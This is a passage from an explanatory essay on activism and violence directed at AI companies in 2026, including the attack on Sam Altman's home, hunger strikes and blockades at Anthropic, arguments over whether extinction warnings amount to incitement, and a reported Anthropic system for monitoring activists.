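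Mowshowitz praised PauseAI, a group on his own side, for condemning the attack unequivocally, and he thought it sincere. But he disliked its claim to be the peaceful path and its suggestion that extreme situations like this one were exactly why the world needed a thriving pause movement. He thought these statements could inflame matters for little benefit. He didn't explain how, but the suggestion can sound like a warning about what will happen if nobody listens to PauseAI.

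Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, made a point similar to Goldman's, but more gently. She said some members were anxious about being associated with the attack, but organizing now mattered even more, "to give people something other than violence to do." Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, offered some historical support, saying that the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed how machines were disrupting their lives, turned to violence after nobody heeded their concerns. The idea is plausible, but this case does little to support it, because Moreno-Gama had found two organizations that offered him something peaceful to do and, if the prosecutors are right, still chose violence.

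Mowshowitz was harsher about Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other co-founder. He called Reichstadter's statement after the attack "quite bad" but didn't quote it or explain his objection. In the same essay he asked people to stop calling AI developers murderers and saying that the companies had brought violence on themselves, so he was probably objecting to similar language. He did not accuse Reichstadter of supporting the attack.

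Stop AI's post of 14 April somewhat distanced the group from this statement by pointing out that Reichstadter was no longer a member. Few outsiders are likely to have noticed. Journalists still introduce him as a co-founder of Stop AI, and he still attends the same protests.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 12 April, two days after the firebombing, the San Francisco Standard reported what appeared to be a second attack on Altman's home. Police had arrested two people in their twenties on suspicion of negligently firing a gun. The next morning, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that there was no indication anyone was targeting his home. Nothing about the incident suggests that it was motivated by a fear of extinction.

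Many people who saw only the headline probably still believe the first version of the story, that Altman's enemies attacked him twice in one weekend. Even Mowshowitz, a careful writer, slipped back into it. He quotes OpenAI's denial and says that nobody knows what motivated the second incident, but a few paragraphs later he writes that approving comments on Instagram had encouraged "what would become the second attack."

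Supporters of AI also made threats. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, said in April that an investor had called for violence against him. Mowshowitz describes accelerationist threats motivated by hope for the cures AI might bring.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

In 2025, before Kirchner disappeared, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), while other protesters held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. The press covered the protest, but neither company responded. When he ended his strike, Reichstadter wrote of a "malignant conspiracy" that flourished under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments." Yudkowsky also has a low opinion of many governments, but he needs them to enforce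 the ban he proposes.

A second hunger strike began outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. Elliot Callender, 22, wants the company to "stop doing RSI," or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that he also wants Anthropic to stop training AI altogether and to spend at least 80% of its "cash and revenue" on lobbying for a treaty. Several people joined his fast on Thanksgiving.

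Callender listed eight conditions and said he would end his hunger strike if Anthropic or anyone else met any one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). His demands sound impossible for a company that had just sold its shares to the public, but they include a warning that "AI might kill everyone", which would cost Anthropic far less than closing its research. On 2 December he was in the tenth day of his strike.

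By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Anthropic stopping alone would do little good, because its researchers and its share of the chips would go to other companies. The demand for lobbying money fits his argument much better, since the money would go towards a rule that binds everyone. A hunger strike also works, if it works at all, by persuading people, so it can help even if the company never gives in. Damaging a company's equipment has no further effect once the company repairs it.

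Some people who share the strikers' fears have objected to hunger strikes. They argue that anyone with time to think should work out carefully how the sacrifice would help before risking his life, and that if his own allies disagree with his reasoning, he is probably wrong. Yudkowsky gave much the same warning in his 2008 essays about people who become convinced that murder would serve the greater good. A hunger striker's mistake is easier to forgive because he mostly harms himself, though it may still kill him.

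Four days before Callender stopped eating, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters. They wanted to remind the public that the company had warned of catastrophe while growing rich. Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that police handcuffed at least four of them for blocking the front doors. The crowd chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one protester away. Reichstadter was among those arrested.

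Callender has as much at stake as the people blocking the doors, and probably more, but the groups' rules treat the two protests differently. PauseAI's ban on lawbreaking doesn't rule out fasting on a public sidewalk, which is ordinarily legal, but it does rule out blocking a door, which is generally illegal, however polite the protesters are. Stop AI judges protests by whether they are violent, so it regards a peaceful blockade as legitimate.

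Neither protest is a threat of the kind discussed here, because nobody inside the building has reason to fear an attack. The blockade does impose the protesters' own rule, that employees may not use their front door, on people who never agreed to it, so Yudkowsky's argument about private rules applies in a very mild form. But people who wait for the police and go quietly to jail still accept the law's final authority, as Wynd Kaufmyn did when she served her sentence for locking OpenAI's doors.

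Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) examines the gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Part of the gap comes from concern about reputation. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI tightly controls its messaging so that nobody will associate it with extreme views. News coverage of an arrest makes that association harder to avoid.

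The cases of Kirchner and Moreno-Gama in 2025 and 2026 are too few to show whether civil disobedience leads people towards violence or keeps them from it. Kirchner's may support PauseAI's caution, because he belonged to Stop AI, which broke the law. But Moreno-Gama spent two years on the server of PauseAI, which forbids lawbreaking, and Stop AI's forum turned him away when he first mentioned violence. Reichstadter, unlike Kirchner, seems to have kept to civil disobedience. In 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and four years later police were still arresting him for blocking a doorway.

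## Whether warning of extinction makes a speaker responsible for attacks

After the attack on Altman's home, several people in government and the AI industry said the pessimists shared the blame. They meant that people who keep telling the public that AI will kill everyone should expect some listener to act on it. They did not claim that anyone had helped the attacker or known his plans.

### The accusation

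Someone who says that a few named companies are about to kill every human being gives listeners what looks like a self-defense argument for attacking those companies. Nearly all listeners will do nothing, but an audience of millions includes some unstable people, and the speaker knows this. Condemning violence may not dissuade them, because Yudkowsky's argument against attacks depends on how AI companies replace their staff and why a ban has to be worldwide, and a person in a mental-health crisis may remember only that everyone is going to die.

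Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, made the accusation on X two days after the attack. Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* reports that he said "the doomers" should examine "what they have helped incite", and that condemning the attack was not enough. He called the attack "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'", slightly misquoting the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Krishnan is almost certainly the unnamed White House official whom Mowshowitz rebuked for equating talk about logical consequences with incitement.

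Calling attacks the "logical outcome" of extinction warnings could mean that anyone who believes the warnings ought to attack, which doesn't follow if attacks can't prevent extinction. It could also mean that some believer will predictably attack, however bad his reasoning, which is the more serious charge.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences", according to Gizmodo. An opinion post on Garry's List went further, claiming that major publications and credentialed spokespeople had "handed" the suspect his worldview and treated burning down laboratories as a defensible position. The leading pessimists had always rejected that position. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) described "AI doomers" in general as throwing firebombs at chief executives,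 although prosecutors had charged only one man with throwing one.

Altman was milder in a blog post published on the day of the attack, saying he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives". He was complaining about "an incendiary article", apparently a long New Yorker investigation of his conduct, though he later said he regretted using the word "incendiary". He said public fear of AI was justified and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Mowshowitz sympathized, but warned that a call to de-escalate can easily become a call to stop mentioning the danger.

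The accusation combines three questions: whether the warnings caused the attack, whether the people who gave them did anything wrong, and whether anyone should restrict such warnings. The answers can differ. A true and necessary warning might cause an attack through no fault of the speaker, and a careless speaker might deserve blame but not a legal penalty.

### Whether the warnings caused the attack

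Moreno-Gama had evidently heard the warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the attack, he also said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race.

It is much less clear whether the man would have attacked anyone without hearing the pessimists. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows whether talk on PauseAI's server influenced him or he joined because he was already afraid. The man's lawyer says he was psychotic. Mowshowitz guesses that the trigger was anxiety about Mythos, an Anthropic model announced that week that was alarmingly good at finding security flaws. If so, news about an AI product may have mattered more than anything the pessimists said about AI in general.

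The man who firebombed Sam Altman's house could also have learned to fear extinction from the AI industry. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes Altman as writing in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In 2023, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. If such warnings made speakers responsible for attacks, Altman would be partly responsible for the firebombing of his own house, which is absurd.

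The executives' statements don't fully clear the pessimists of responsibility, however. Yudkowsky speaks with far more certainty than Altman and says the companies must be stopped, while the executives usually add that AI could also do enormous good. A frightened listener could reasonably interpret the two messages differently.

What the critics allege is usually called "stochastic terrorism" ("stochastic" means random). *Stochastic terrorism* (Angove, 2024) describes it as the idea that influential people may demonize a target and so inspire unknown people to attack it. Suppose a message gives each listener a one-in-ten-million chance of committing an attack they would not otherwise have committed, and 20 million people hear it. On average it causes two attacks, and the chance of at least one is about 86%, though nobody can predict who the attacker will be.

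Nobody knows how likely a warning about AI is to lead a listener to violence, and one firebombing is far too little evidence to estimate it. Blaming speakers because someone in a large audience might turn violent would also mean blaming anyone who tells a large audience about a grave wrong, including opponents of abortion and critics of a war.

Tenobrus, a pseudonymous writer whom both Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz quote with approval, calls the term "unfalsifiable". He notes that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used it against Republicans who criticized her, and that the right used it against people protesting immigration enforcement. The blogger Scott Alexander has also written against the term, citing accusations from several political camps. Tenobrus exaggerates a little, since a researcher could in principle compare how often people attack after hearing different messages, but the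 theory is nearly impossible to test as an explanation of a single attack.

### Whether the speaker is at fault

A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay objected that courts jail drunk drivers for deaths they never intended but could have foreseen. By that reasoning, a speaker who can foresee an attack shares the blame for it. But drunk driving has no benefit that could justify the risk, whereas a warning may save lives. And a warning leads to violence only if someone else decides to attack.

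A better comparison is someone who shouts that a theater is on fire and causes a fatal crush. Whether he did wrong depends mainly on whether he had good reason to think there was a fire, and whether he could have got people out more safely. To settle the matter, Krishnan therefore needed not only to point to the attack but also to show that the danger is not real or that the pessimists describe it recklessly.

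A critic could argue that Yudkowsky is reckless. One of Alexander's readers suggested that anyone whose accusation might lead to violence has a special duty to check the facts first. Yudkowsky has thought about AI for decades, but if the evidence supports a 10% chance of extinction and he tells people it is 99%, he gives them a stronger motive for violence than an accurate estimate would. This criticism applies much less to people like Hubinger and Shlegeris, who give lower figures and say how unsure they are.

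In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky concedes that the movement's leaders "do have some responsibility to ask their people to please behave themselves." He says they do ask, and that nobody should expect them to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is. He writes that speech about important matters should not be "held hostage to the whim of any madman" who acts against everything those leaders have said.

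He also concedes that it makes sense for society to penalize a faction that seems to benefit from violence, even if its leaders disown the attackers, because leaders could otherwise send out assassins and then deny it. But he argues that society goes too far when the faction's opponents benefit from the violence and try to provoke it. He compares this to police who let looters join a march and then prevent the marchers from stopping them.

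Asking followers to be peaceful is a modest duty for someone who expects to alarm millions of people. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, thinks more is needed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026) that it would be wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he said that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, so preventing radicalization "needs to be an active, ongoing effort."

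Some of the accusers are open to the same accusation. One told the pessimists that if AI leaders were likely to cause extinction, "assassinations are clearly justified." An unstable person who already expects extinction would conclude from this that assassination is justified, which is the belief the pessimists try to talk him out of. Yudkowsky notices the danger but declines to make a show of outrage, and says the accusers also have a right to say what they believe.

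### What American law would punish

The US Supreme Court set the test for incitement in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had said at a filmed rally that there might be "revengeance" against the government. Under the First Amendment, a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend it to happen and their speech is both "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it.

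The pessimists' warnings fall far short of incitement. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which cautions readers against violence, came out seven months before the attack. The Supreme Court has protected much more threatening speech. In 1982, it ruled for a Mississippi civil rights leader who had said that boycott violators would have their necks broken. It did so partly because nearly all the later violence came weeks or months after the speech.

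American law also punishes threats, even those that don't explicitly call for killing. An anti-abortion website called the Nuremberg Files listed the names of doctors who performed abortions and crossed out the names of those who had been murdered. In 2002, a federal appeals court ruled six to five that the doctors' names on this list, combined with "wanted"-style posters, amounted to threats that the Constitution did not protect. Unlike a statement that superintelligence would kill everyone, the document that police allegedly found on Moreno-Gama, with its names and addresses of AI executives, resembles that list.

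Few of the accusers have proposed a new law. Shoshana Weissmann came close to asking for silence in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. She wrote that people "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence and that "It has to stop." Mowshowitz objects that she offers no argument about whether the idea is true.

Any rule broad enough to silence Yudkowsky would also have covered Altman's 2015 post and the statement Altman signed in 2023. Such a rule would do serious harm even if extinction is unlikely. Yudkowsky argues that Mythos could already have done as much damage as a hostile state, which makes the freedom to criticize AI more important. PauseAI says that without organized, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". PauseAI has an interest in making this prediction, but silencing the campaigners would do little to reassure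 someone who already believes them.

### Which words to drop

Mowshowitz thinks speakers can reduce the risk of attacks without hiding what they believe. He asks them to stop calling AI developers "evil", "murderers" or, worse, "mass murderers" and "child murderers". He also asks them not to respond to an attack by asking what people expected, saying that the companies brought it on themselves, or calling it the inevitable result of nobody stopping the companies. He wants people to avoid such language even if they think it is accurate.

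Mowshowitz is equally firm that people may warn of extinction if they believe the warning. In his view, someone who believes that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence should say so. He describes that sentence as "Not moral blame. Cause and effect." People may also state their probability of doom, or say that one thing will follow from another if they are more than about 90% sure. If they believe it, they may call Mythos a weapon of mass destruction or say that creating minds more powerful than humans threatens humanity's existence.

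The same commenter who mentioned drunk drivers found it strange to separate an effect from moral responsibility for it. Listeners can get from "building this will kill everyone" to "the people building it are killers" on their own, so Mowshowitz's rules leave much of the motive in place. The rules are still good, because "murderer" implies an intention to kill, and Yudkowsky's own theory is that AI executives don't see the danger. The word also shifts attention from a technology that many companies could build to a particular person who could be attacked at home. If demonizing a target makes speech dangerous, as the definition of stochastic terrorism implies, words like "murderer" are the most likely to be dangerous.

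Mowshowitz also says that people who find violent attackers echoing their rhetoric should "take a hard look" at their messaging. Krishnan made a similar demand but objected to the prediction of extinction itself, while Mowshowitz wants people to keep making the prediction and stop insulting those who disagree.

### What extremism researchers said in 2026

Jordyn Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, gave the critics some support in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and become more willing to take extreme action. The Islamic State, for example, has used a vision of the end times to justify its brutality. But most of the alarming statements she quotes come from industry leaders, including Altman, Musk and the investor Peter Thiel. She asks them to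 be open about the risks while keeping to facts.

Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they believed they were living in the end times. This suggests that apocalyptic belief alone rarely makes people violent. Another of her examples is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat. But none of the dead, who included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, worked for an AI company.

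In November, Abrams cited survey research that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. Her GNET article, *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), warns that extremists can use social media to turn legitimate grievances about technology into violence. The association doesn't show which came first. People who distrust every institution might fear technology and approve of violence regardless of what they had heard about superintelligence.

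Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported that other experts blamed AI's promoters, saying that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. An executive who tells workers that AI will take their jobs and that nobody can stop it gives them a grievance and leaves them no peaceful remedy. Pessimists who campaign for a ban at least tell people that governments could still act.

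Many grievances against AI are unrelated to extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a datacenter, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* lists jobs, energy, water and surveillance among the reasons people oppose AI, and cautions that two incidents do not establish a unified movement. Mowshowitz predicts that over the next several years, most concern about AI-related violence will have nothing to do with extinction.

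### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

While researchers still disagreed, major AI companies were hiring specialists in national security and counterterrorism, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*. On 9 September 2026, The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. The magazine said the company was watching for activists near its executives and protests near its property. It also said the company was trying to predict incidents, an approach the article called "pre-crime", and sometimes reported suspects to the police before any crime took place.

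*Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) is based on job postings and interviews with senior security officials at Anthropic. The company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, so they are the closest thing to its own account. Boguslaw contrasts the system with Anthropic's refusal earlier in the year to let the US military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance.

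After the events of April, any AI company would reasonably want to know whether somebody planned to attack its staff. Stop AI itself had warned companies about Kirchner, but it had a specific reason to fear him. Watching people just because they oppose AI development is much harder to justify, since nearly all of them are peaceful. The First Amendment offers them little protection, because it restrains governments rather than private companies.

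Researchers quoted by AlterNet warned that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more people towards violence. It could also deprive companies of warnings, because campaigners are often the first to notice that one of their own has become dangerous, and they may be slower to call a company's security team if they think it is already watching them.
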